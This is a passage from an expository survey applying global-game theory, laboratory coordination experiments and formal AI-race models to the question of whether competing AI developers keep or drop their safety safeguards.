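The promise of a late peacekeeping intervention has a similarly mixed effect. If the groups know π, it makes war more likely, because it shortens the suffering that deters an attacker. If each group is privately unsure of π, it can make war less likely, because it also limits the losses of a group attacked by surprise. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps these findings on weapons, inequality and intervention. The findings are consistent with the contrast between the Cold War and the civil wars, but this is not a test of the model, which can produce several patterns depending on how destructive each additional weapon is.

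A government could apply a comparable policy to the developers by promising to cover part of the loss from being the only careful one. Suppose the promise reduced that loss from 1 to 0.7. If θ = 0.4 were common knowledge, restraint and racing would both remain stable, and the promise would not determine which occurred. If each developer instead had slight private doubt about θ, the promise would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which is below θ, so both would keep their safeguards and the government would almost never have to pay.

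### Doubt about motives and doubt about facts

The two models use the two kinds of uncertainty that Carlsson and van Damme distinguished. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government is unsure of the other's private motives, while in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, both sides are unsure of the same fact and estimate it.

Because of this, independent doubts must be wide before they force a race, whereas doubt about a shared θ can force one even when it is very narrow. Suppose that a developer with a θ of 0.4 is 95 percent sure that its rival's own, independent θ is between 0.35 and 0.45, and leaves a 5 percent chance that it is negative. The multiplier condition fails, because almost no rivals lie between the reckless few with a negative θ and those near 0.4. Both developers can therefore keep their safeguards, just as they could when each faced a small, independent risk of a financial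 crisis. But if they share a single θ of 0.4 and estimate it with errors of up to 0.05, both drop them, as in the 1993 model.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, use the two world wars to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about motives and uncertainty about military technology. Other states were unsure what Germany wanted before the Second World War, whereas the important uncertainty before the First, in their view, was about military technology and whether it favoured the attacker. Historians dispute such readings, and Baliga and Sjöström concede that many rulers probably acted from a mixture of greed, fear and honour.

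Acharya and Ramsay model the second situation. Two countries each receive a slightly inaccurate signal about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and cooperation is never dominant. If defection is risk-dominant in the stag hunt, they always defect, even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy and that the other is certain of this too. Talk helps much less than it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. If only one country can send a message, chosen from a finite list, talk makes no difference. If each can send one of two messages, cooperation still has zero probability when each side needs to be more than 87.5 percent sure that the other will cooperate. Both results require that each country always prefer the other to cooperate, and Acharya and Ramsay do not know how far the results extend. An important difference is that restraint is dominant for the developers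 when θ is above 1.

AI developers are probably unsure both about the danger they share and about how much a rival's founders want to win. These doubts have different remedies. Evidence that a rival is sincere helps with doubts about its motives, but two sincere companies can still race because they are unsure about the danger.

A developer may also misread what its rival has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish a side's uncertainty about its rival's preferences or capabilities (mistrust) from its mistakes about the rival's actions (misperception) and its uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much the rival trusts it (misunderstanding). Two sides that meet repeatedly eventually return to cooperation if both see the same misleading evidence, but one mistake can start a permanent conflict if each sees only its own evidence.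 For example, if developer A wrongly concluded from developer B's fast release that B had skipped its tests, B might take A's response for unprovoked aggression.

That favours openness about actions, but openness about negotiations is less clearly useful. According to *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), public pledges are better than private back-channels if a single visible success leads everyone to forgive past conflicts. Otherwise back-channels are better, because a publicised failure makes later offers harder to believe.

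### Safeguards are not weapons

A weapon protects its owner against a rival's weapons, but dropping safeguards only keeps a developer from falling behind and doesn't protect it from a rival's accidents. Arming also costs money, whereas dropping safeguards saves it. The arms race calculations still apply to developers as long as the payoffs rank in the same order. An accident that harms both developers can change that order, and its effect depends on how it happens.

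Suppose first that a disaster becomes likely only if both developers drop their safeguards, and that this risk then lowers each developer's expected payoff by 0.3. At θ = 0.4, a developer whose rival drops its safeguards now gains 0.3 instead of 0.6 by dropping its own. This weaker preemptive incentive lowers the global-game threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which is below θ, so both developers keep their safeguards. If the expected loss is above 0.6, each keeps them whatever the other does.

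If it is above 1, a developer has more reason to be careful when its rival is careless than when its rival is careful, so fear no longer spreads. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds a similar reversal between states. One state's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little harm and moving first is a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise.

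Suppose instead that one developer dropping its safeguards is enough to cause the disaster. An expected loss of 0.3 again lowers the threshold to 0.35, this time by reducing the predatory incentive. But a developer whose rival has dropped its safeguards cannot prevent the disaster by keeping its own, so it still gains 0.6 by dropping them. Under common knowledge, it therefore remains an equilibrium at θ = 0.4 for both to drop their safeguards, however bad the disaster would be.

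In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The leading firm can then have a reason to pause on its own, unlike the leader in an arms race, because a follower that keeps racing adds no danger until it catches up. Grace (2026) goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* and doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, since going fast may not be good even for the company that does it.

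Secrecy may also work differently for AI companies than for states. In one of the models in *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small country does not know which of two types of larger power it faces. A greedy power would attack if the country were unarmed, and a fearful one would attack if it were armed. Hiding whether it is armed can prevent an attack, and compulsory inspections can bring one about. AI companies have no comparable attack to deter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its internal capabilities for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes joint restraint harder to sustain.

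## 2004 to 2026: laboratory tests

Economists have also tested global games in the laboratory, usually with students who earn small sums. Each player chooses between a sure option, which pays a fixed amount, and a joint option, which pays more but only if enough others choose it too. For AI developers, keeping safeguards is the joint option and dropping them is the sure one. The theory predicts that two players with accurate private signals will choose the joint option only where it is risk-dominant.

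### Fifteen students and a moving prize

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels based the experiment in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) on the 1998 model of currency attacks. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Each session had fifteen students, who did not talk to each other and earned between €14 and €22 on average.

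In every situation, the computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90. The sure option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The joint option paid Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. In most sessions, it required (80 − Y)/4 students, which is ten at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 of the sessions. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y.

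About 92 percent of the students' strategies were threshold strategies that avoided dominated choices, whichever kind of information the students had. With a little practice, the number of students using such strategies rose from fewer than 11 out of 15 in the first round to nearly 13 in the second. The next table gives the average value of Y above which the joint option succeeded, for sessions with the (80 − Y)/4 rule. The payoff-dominant threshold is the one that would have earned the students most.

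| Sure option pays | Payoff-dominant threshold | Global-game prediction | Observed, private signals | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Students with private signals came close to the prediction when the sure option paid 20, but they chose the joint option far more often than predicted when it paid 50. For the two developers, the payoff-dominant threshold is 0 and the global-game threshold is 0.5. On that scale, these students' thresholds correspond very roughly to 0.55 when the sure option paid 20 and 0.15 when it paid 50. Developers at θ = 0.4 would drop their safeguards if they behaved like the first set of students and keep them if they behaved like the second.

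The theory more accurately predicted the direction of changes in students' choices. They were less likely to choose the joint option when the sure option paid more or when success required more people, as global games imply.

The theory did worse at predicting behavior under public information, which it said could lead different sessions to settle on very different thresholds. Thresholds varied about as much between sessions with public information as between sessions with private signals. Public information also lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which made successful joint action slightly more likely. This effect hurts a central bank, because the joint action is an attack on its currency, but it would help developers who want joint restraint.

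In his lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann adds that students with public information behaved as if each of the others would choose the joint option with probability 0.6 to 0.7. He also reports two private-signal sessions of 40 rounds in which students never converged on the predicted threshold. His explanation is that they all earned more by staying away from it.

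### Learning not to trust a partner

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) tested a two-player game on 176 students. The students played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with changing partners. The joint option paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The sure option paid X, which was equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. At X = 50, a player has to be 62.5 percent sure that the partner will choose the joint option, which is close to the 60 percent that a developer needs at θ = 0.4.

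Private signals narrowed X to two or three neighbouring values. Four rounds of elimination then rule out the joint option at every signal. Students whose signal most favoured the joint option, showing that X was 50 or 60, chose it a third of the time over the whole experiment but only 12 percent of the time by the end. Students who saw that X was exactly 50 chose it 62 percent of the time. Part of this gap may be because the sure option was worth 54 on average to students with the private signal, but the result still supports the idea that slight doubt leads people to the risk-dominant action.

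However, the result depended on strong incentives. In another treatment, Cabrales and colleagues made a wrong choice cost 60 percent less without changing how sure a player had to be that the partner would choose the joint option. Of the eight groups with private signals, four settled on the sure option and two on the joint option. The other two still chose the joint option 60 and 66 percent of the time at the same signal. Elimination gives the same answer in both treatments, so the theory cannot explain the difference.

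Nothing in the students' written comments suggested that they were eliminating strategies. They seem to have stopped choosing the joint option after it had paid them nothing a few times. The sure option was also risk-dominant at every value of X, so the experiment could not show whether slight doubt would also lead people to choose the joint option when that option is risk-dominant.

### When precise signals bring people together

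Szkup and Trevino obtained a very different result in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020). They had 202 students at New York University play 50 rounds each, always with the same partner. The joint option cost 18 and generally paid a return only if both players chose it. The return was normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. The sure option paid nothing.

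Both players gain from the joint option if the return is above 18, and it is risk-dominant above 36, because an even chance of receiving 36 just covers the cost of 18. Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of the private signals. In some sessions, they also asked students to estimate the return and the probability that their partner had chosen the joint option.

| Standard error of the signal | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when students also reported beliefs |
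|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both see the return) | several possible | 21.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

In theory, more accurate signals should raise the threshold towards 36. When signals were very accurate, students' thresholds instead moved towards 18, and they earned 34.5 on average, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned at the predicted threshold. When both players could see the return, more than three quarters of students used a threshold of exactly 18.

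A return of 30 requires the same 60 percent confidence as θ = 0.4. When the signal was 30 and the error was 1, the theory predicts the sure option, but the average student chose the joint one. With errors of 10 or 20, the average student in the sessions without belief questions chose the sure option. If developers behaved like these students, better private evidence about θ could move them from racing to restraint, which the 1993 theory does not predict.

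Students' answers to the belief questions may explain this. They estimated the return quite well, but were more confident in their partners than the theory predicts when signals were accurate, and less confident when signals were poor. For the joint option to be worth choosing at a return of 19.2, a student must be about 94 percent sure that the partner will choose it too. Szkup and Trevino found that the reported beliefs were close to how often partners actually chose the joint option, so the optimism was largely self-fulfilling.

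Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when they changed partners every round, so fixed partners probably do not explain the contrast with Cabrales and colleagues. The difference may instead arise because the return was above 36 in about 61 percent of rounds, so students often saw the joint option succeed, whereas in the earlier experiment the odds were always against it. When private doubt is small, experience seems able to decide the outcome, and people do not always settle on the risk-dominant action.

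### Public signals and beliefs about beliefs

The elimination argument needs many levels of belief, but Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned through no more than three. In the theory's favor, people may have private doubts even when they all see the same number. Frydman and Nunnari, in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, study players who make small errors in working out what a payoff is worth to them. In theory, such errors can remove the multiple equilibria, as noisy signals do. The experiment supported the model's prediction that the frequency of coordination depends on the public information and on the range of values it comes from. Such errors might also explain why it mattered so little whether the students in Frankfurt and Barcelona saw Y exactly.

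Players in experiments give extra weight to public evidence. Camille Cornand added a public signal to the currency-attack experiment in 2006, and Cabrales and colleagues report that players relied on it more than on their private signal. Ziegler tested how well a sender can persuade several people at once and found that public messages were the most persuasive, as theory predicts for players who want to do what the others do.

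People may even coordinate on a public signal that contains no information about the payoffs. In an experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), players readily based their choices on random signals that were public and conspicuous. Private signals weakened this effect. But when the private signals were also random and highly correlated, players sometimes followed them, although doing so was not an equilibrium. Two AI companies might similarly treat a dramatic news story as a cue to race even if they learned nothing new about θ from it.

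In *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (2025), Brocas and Carrillo gave groups a common goal but let members share noisy information only with their neighbours in a network. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer connections, where small pockets of people held on to mistaken beliefs. Private exchanges between pairs of AI companies could therefore fail in the same way even if the companies had no conflict of interest.

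### People in an AI race

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 use the language of AI development. Both study repeated races in which players know the payoffs and receive no private signals about them, so neither tests a global game.

In July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched people in pairs to choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. After five rounds, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who reproduced the game for language models in August, give the payoffs for each round:

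| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie get 50 each. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A player who loses faces no such risk and keeps its round payoffs.

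A race lasts nine rounds on average. For a race of exactly that length, the rules imply these expected payoffs per player:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | A single Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.2 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 103.0 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 99.4 | 6.8 |

A player can take the whole prize with one Unsafe choice if the rival never reacts. Players therefore have a strong reason to exploit a careful rival, which developers in the stag hunt lack, as well as a reason to fear a careless one. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, both players do slightly better if they both race throughout than if they are both careful.

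Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more Safe choices at a risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference, and Unsafe choices were frequent at all three levels of risk. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The other findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants.

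The clearest of these is that people reacted to their rival. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were 80 to 90 percent higher, other things equal. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and only in the analysis that took first-round choices into account. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they used the same competitive rules in every treatment, so the experiment did not test that remedy.

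### Language models and trading algorithms

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race and ran versions with three to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they used 41 short questions to check whether a model could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels of the two actions, could alter its later choices.

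Models with similar overall shares of Unsafe choices could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Pham and colleagues conclude that people are more diverse than the models, which tend towards extreme policies. Adding players had no consistent effect, but these races cannot isolate the effect of having more competitors because adding players also changed the payoffs. With five players, a Safe choice loses 0.2 per round even if everyone chooses Safe. The results provide little evidence about how a company would behave, but they are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for executives in such research.

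Language models can coordinate well in simpler settings. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in games played once without communication. In most kinds of two-player game, the copies did better than the equilibrium benchmark, but teams were far less reliable. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself improved its coordination only slightly.

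*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) compares the behaviour of a simpler kind of AI with the threshold predicted by global-game theory. Its AI traders use Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and gradually favours those that have been profitable. Yang ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each version of a currency-attack game. With inaccurate private signals, the traders attacked less often than the theory predicts. With accurate ones, they sometimes attacked so readily that they lost money on average. Their threshold rose as signals became more accurate, as the theory predicts, whereas that of the students in New York did not. Yang attributes the departures from theory to the learning method, which averages past profits without modelling what the other traders know.

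### From students to companies

An AI company may risk its survival, which is far more than the few euros students risk in experiments. Heinemann's slides report two sessions with higher stakes, which paid one euro per point for one randomly selected situation in each half. When the sure option paid €20, the threshold rose from about 42 to 56 with private signals and from about 38 to 47 with public information. Heinemann attributes this to risk aversion. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that experiments with small stakes may overstate how readily companies would rely on one another.

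The small number of leading AI developers, by contrast, is a reason to expect better coordination. In older experiments that Heinemann and colleagues summarise, pairs reached the better outcome even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had seen coordination work elsewhere. A handful of developers is closer to a pair than to a group of 15, although the students had no shareholders or governments pressing them to win.

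Companies also have fewer chances to learn than the students in Barcelona, who took about 30 rounds to settle on the sure option. A company may face only a few comparable decisions about its safeguards. It can prepare for each one more carefully than a student can, and it can talk to its rivals, which most of these experiments did not allow. But it does not know the payoffs or the size of its rivals' errors, which the experimenters explained in advance.

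The exact threshold of 0.5 is therefore a poor forecast for real developers. The predicted direction of the payoff effects, which matched the students' choices, is a better guide. A subsidy for careful companies would probably make restraint more likely, even if nobody could say at which θ restraint would begin. The AI-race results are harder to apply to real developers, because an Unsafe choice there could set back only the player who made it, whereas an accident at one company can harm its rivals and the public.

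## 2016 to 2026: models of AI races with uncertain rivals

The developers' game reduces everything at stake to one number, θ. In most published models of AI races, which are more detailed, one accident can ruin every competitor, and each competitor chooses how careful to be or when to stop. None of these models appears to be a global game, but they include uncertainties that the developers' game leaves out, such as how capable a rival is, whether it has already stopped and whether its warnings are honest.

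### How capable is the rival?

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger can rise when teams learn more about capabilities, including their own.

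A case with two teams shows why. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, not even its own, both choose full safety, because cutting safety a little improves a team's chances too little to be worthwhile. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead, because a rival that took no care would overtake a more careful leader. The average risk is then 42 percent. When the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4, the lead is only 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent.

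This result assumes that the better performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker performer can win by luck. Two states compete for a new military technology, and a state that leads by d in performance has odds of e^(md) to 1 of winning, where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time when m is 2, and almost always when m is 20.

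If two states know that they are equally capable, and losing is again as bad as a disaster, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is below 2. The risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 50 percent at m = 4 and 90 percent at m = 20. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when races are highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

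They also find that a race is more dangerous when more of the overall risk depends on the loser's safety level instead of the winner's. This matters for AI because a company that comes second may still release a dangerous system.

In this model, each state's capability is independent of its rival's, whereas a global game requires uncertainty about something the players share. Both states also know exactly how much risk each level of safety brings. The model has only one equilibrium in which both states follow the same rule, so private uncertainty is not needed to select one outcome from several.

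Sharing research findings can slow a race, whereas learning that a rival's capabilities are close gives a lab a reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) considers labs that gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the takeoff period, when AI advances fastest, in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead by hurrying, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result depends on complete openness, since a lab that held back a finding could get ahead again.

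### A ceiling on the race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it.

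In their model, two firms improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of disaster, λ (lambda), depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and both firms know its exact value at every level of technology. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology, which the firms could reach only by going further.

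If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology never passes a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. When a firm's rival has stopped level with it, the firm can continue alone and its profits will grow at some rate, but it risks losing everything at the rate λ. The ceiling is the level at which λ first equals that growth rate. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then have no reason to continue, even with the chance of an unchallenged lead, so neither firm goes further.

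Perfect observation prevents endless racing, but competition still raises the ceiling on how far the firms go. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its product at a rate of 0.3. It also wins the firm a larger share of the market, which adds another 0.5 when the two firms are tied. The hazard at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t), and the ceiling is about 3.5, where the hazard reaches the combined gain of 0.8. If the firms always split the market equally, the extra 0.5 would vanish and both would stop at about 1.0. The floor, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, is about 1.9, so the better technology ends up between 1.9 and 3.5.

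### When a stop takes time to notice

A firm can end a research programme without its rival finding out for months, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate ω is one divided by the average delay. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

The paper isolates the effect of delay with an example in which the hazard is constant, λ = 1. If time is in years, disaster comes after one year of racing on average. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of α = 0.5 a year, its rival's development lowers them at β = 0.25, and firms discount future profits at r = 0.1. This example breaks the paper's condition that r > α − β, but all the values below are finite. Because λ is greater than α from the start, the ceiling is zero, and with immediate observation both firms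 would stop at once. The next table shows what a firm can expect for each unit of its current profits.

| Course of events | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

With these values, as in the developers' stag hunt, stopping together is far better than racing, but stopping alone is worse than either.

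Now suppose a firm stops first, and its rival will stop as soon as it notices. Writing R for the value of racing forever and S₀ for the value of stopping against a rival that never does, the value of stopping first is

S(ω) = S₀ + (1/r − S₀) × ω/(ω + r + λ + β).

The last fraction is the weight on the good outcome. It rises with the detection rate, because a quicker rival leaves less time for disaster to strike or for the stopped firm to lose ground. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

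ω > rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 in the example, or an average delay of 15 years. With a delay that long, there is only a one in sixteen chance that the rival notices before a disaster, but the prize is so large that the gamble breaks even.

If detection is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, and so is stopping together at once. If it is faster, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second. With an average detection delay of a tenth of a year, a firm that stops first has an expected payoff of 8.9, compared with 9.5 for one that continues until it learns its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep racing for a while, in what economists call a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough detection, the expected extra racing is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

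### When the rival may never stop

So far, the firms have been sure that they are both rational. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm has some probability of being a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If p is the probability that the rival is rational, the prior odds of rationality are p/(1 − p). For example, odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8 percent.

Rational firms can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. In both cases, a firm that stops against a reckless rival loses R − S₀, or 0.44, compared with racing on. Its gain against a rational rival depends on which way it stops.

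For stopping together, the tempting alternative is to wait and check. A firm that expects its rival to stop today can keep racing until it has confirmation, and stop then. If the rival has indeed stopped, this is worth

W(ω) = (r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)).

Stopping on time is worth 1/r against a rational rival, so the gain from not waiting is 1/r − W(ω). Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium only if the odds are at least

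(R − S₀) / (1/r − W(ω)).

For stopping first, the alternative is to race forever, and the gain against a rational rival is S(ω) − R. When S(ω) is above R, stopping first is worthwhile if the odds are at least

(R − S₀) / (S(ω) − R).

Faster detection raises both W and S. It therefore makes the threshold for stopping together higher and the threshold for stopping first lower.

If the firms' odds are 0.09, the threshold for stopping together passes them when ω reaches about 0.43, an average delay of 2.3 years. The threshold for stopping first falls to 0.09 only when ω reaches about 1.79, an average delay of just under seven months. For any ω between these values, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. The table compares the options at three detection rates, with the same odds. Stopping together is worth 1.51 at every rate, and racing forever is worth 1.18.

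| Detection rate | Average delay (years) | Wait and check | Stop first | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.45 | 0.88 | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.53 | 0.95 | Both firms race forever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.20 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When detection is slow, disaster may well come before a firm has proof that its rival has stopped, so a rational firm prefers to stop at the agreed time despite the risk that its rival is reckless. When the detection delay falls to two years, waiting becomes slightly better than stopping, but its payoff is 1.53 only if the rival stops. If both firms wait, neither sees the other stop, and they race until the disaster. At a delay of six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to notice soon enough, so stopping first is better than racing even though the rival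 is probably reckless. Stopping at the same moment is still not stable because waiting has a higher payoff, so restraint depends on one firm stopping first and the other following.

The guarantee at high detection rates is weak when trust is this low. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once the odds are above the threshold for stopping first, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most

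(threshold odds / actual odds)².

At a detection rate of 2 and odds of 0.09, this limit is 90 percent. Even immediate detection would lower it only to 30 percent. If the odds were 0.5, meaning a one in three chance that the rival was rational, the limit at a detection rate of 2 would be about 3 percent. These are upper limits, and some equilibria fall well below them.

Faster detection is harmful only within a narrow range of trust, which in this example is a probability of about 7 to 12 percent that the rival is rational. Below that range, firms cannot stop together at any detection rate. Above it, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails, so racing is never the only equilibrium. The range depends on the hazard, λ. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, racing would be less dangerous, firms would need more trust before stopping, and the range would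 be about 34 to 42 percent. Firms whose trust in each other lay in that range could lose by moving from slow to moderately fast monitoring, though they might have raced anyway with slow monitoring.

### How this differs from a global game

Both firms in *Racing to Ruin* know the hazard and how it changes with technology, and each knows that the other knows. They are uncertain about what the rival has done and what type of firm it is. In a global game, each firm would instead have its own slightly inaccurate estimate of λ. Because Fudenberg and Koh's model lacks these private estimates, it still has two possible outcomes at intermediate levels of trust, as the developers' game does under common knowledge. Nobody appears to have worked out whether adding them would select one of the two outcomes.

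The reckless type resembles the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model that build weapons whatever their rivals do. But in the AI race model, a small chance of facing such a rival does not set off a spiral of fear, because all rational firms have the same known payoffs and none is almost as aggressive as the reckless type.

The firms in these models also never change type. Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that real intentions are so fixed. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. A government may get new leaders, or its current leaders may become more aggressive as their power grows, so evidence of restraint that would convince adversaries if types were fixed may not convince them. Companies can change their leaders and aims too.

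The assumption that danger ends when development ends also matters. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* considers a hazard that persists at the level the technology has reached. If that hazard is constant, as in the example, stopping brings no safety and both firms continue forever. If it grows with the technology, stopping still prevents it from getting worse. An AI system that is dangerous mainly while a company is training and testing it fits the original assumption better than one that criminals can use for years after its release.

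Irreversible stopping is also a better model of closing a laboratory for good than of pausing training, which is easy to resume. In the September 2026 sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume. Safety research in their model advances steadily, and disaster is possible whenever the best technology is ahead of it. They find that earlier disclosure only helps, because it limits the secret lead that a firm can build.

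Restraint can withstand longer periods of secrecy when the hazard is higher. Suppose a firm's profits change at a rate of 2 with its own progress and 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety, the firms can keep pace with safety research as long as new technology stays hidden for no more than about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Below 0.5, restraint fails however briefly technology stays hidden, because racing is more profitable. At 1 or above, restraint is possible however long technology stays hidden.

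In the sequel, each firm is certain that the other is rational, so neither gains by waiting to check whether its rival is the reckless type. Yet joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so shorter delays can make restraint possible without ensuring that the firms choose it.

### Warnings that a rival may not believe

A developer that finds evidence of serious danger could show it to its rival. But the rival may suspect a trick, since a developer that was falling behind would also want everyone else to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

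The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a delay in responding to changed conditions, as when a thermostat lets a room get quite cold before turning on the heating. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they will act only when the risk is very high. As a result, even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

The other result is that disclosing only the most alarming evidence may make a lab's rival trust that evidence less. For example, suppose a test gives an alarming result 20 percent of the time even when there is no danger. If a lab ran only three tests, a harmless system would produce three alarming results less than 1 percent of the time. But if the lab ran ten tests and showed only the worst three, a harmless system would produce at least three alarming results 32 percent of the time. A rival that does not know how many tests the lab ran therefore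 has good reason to discount the three it sees.

The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. This is an obstacle when one lab is far ahead, because the leader may discover a danger before its rivals have a system on which to reproduce it.

The early-warning model is closer to a global game than the others are, because each lab has private evidence of danger. But players in the basic global game cannot show each other their signals, and each signal is a measurement that nobody has manipulated, with errors that follow a known pattern. The labs must decide whether to reveal their evidence and whether to believe each other's. Their distrust would matter even if both warning systems were perfectly accurate, as long as neither lab could check the other's system.

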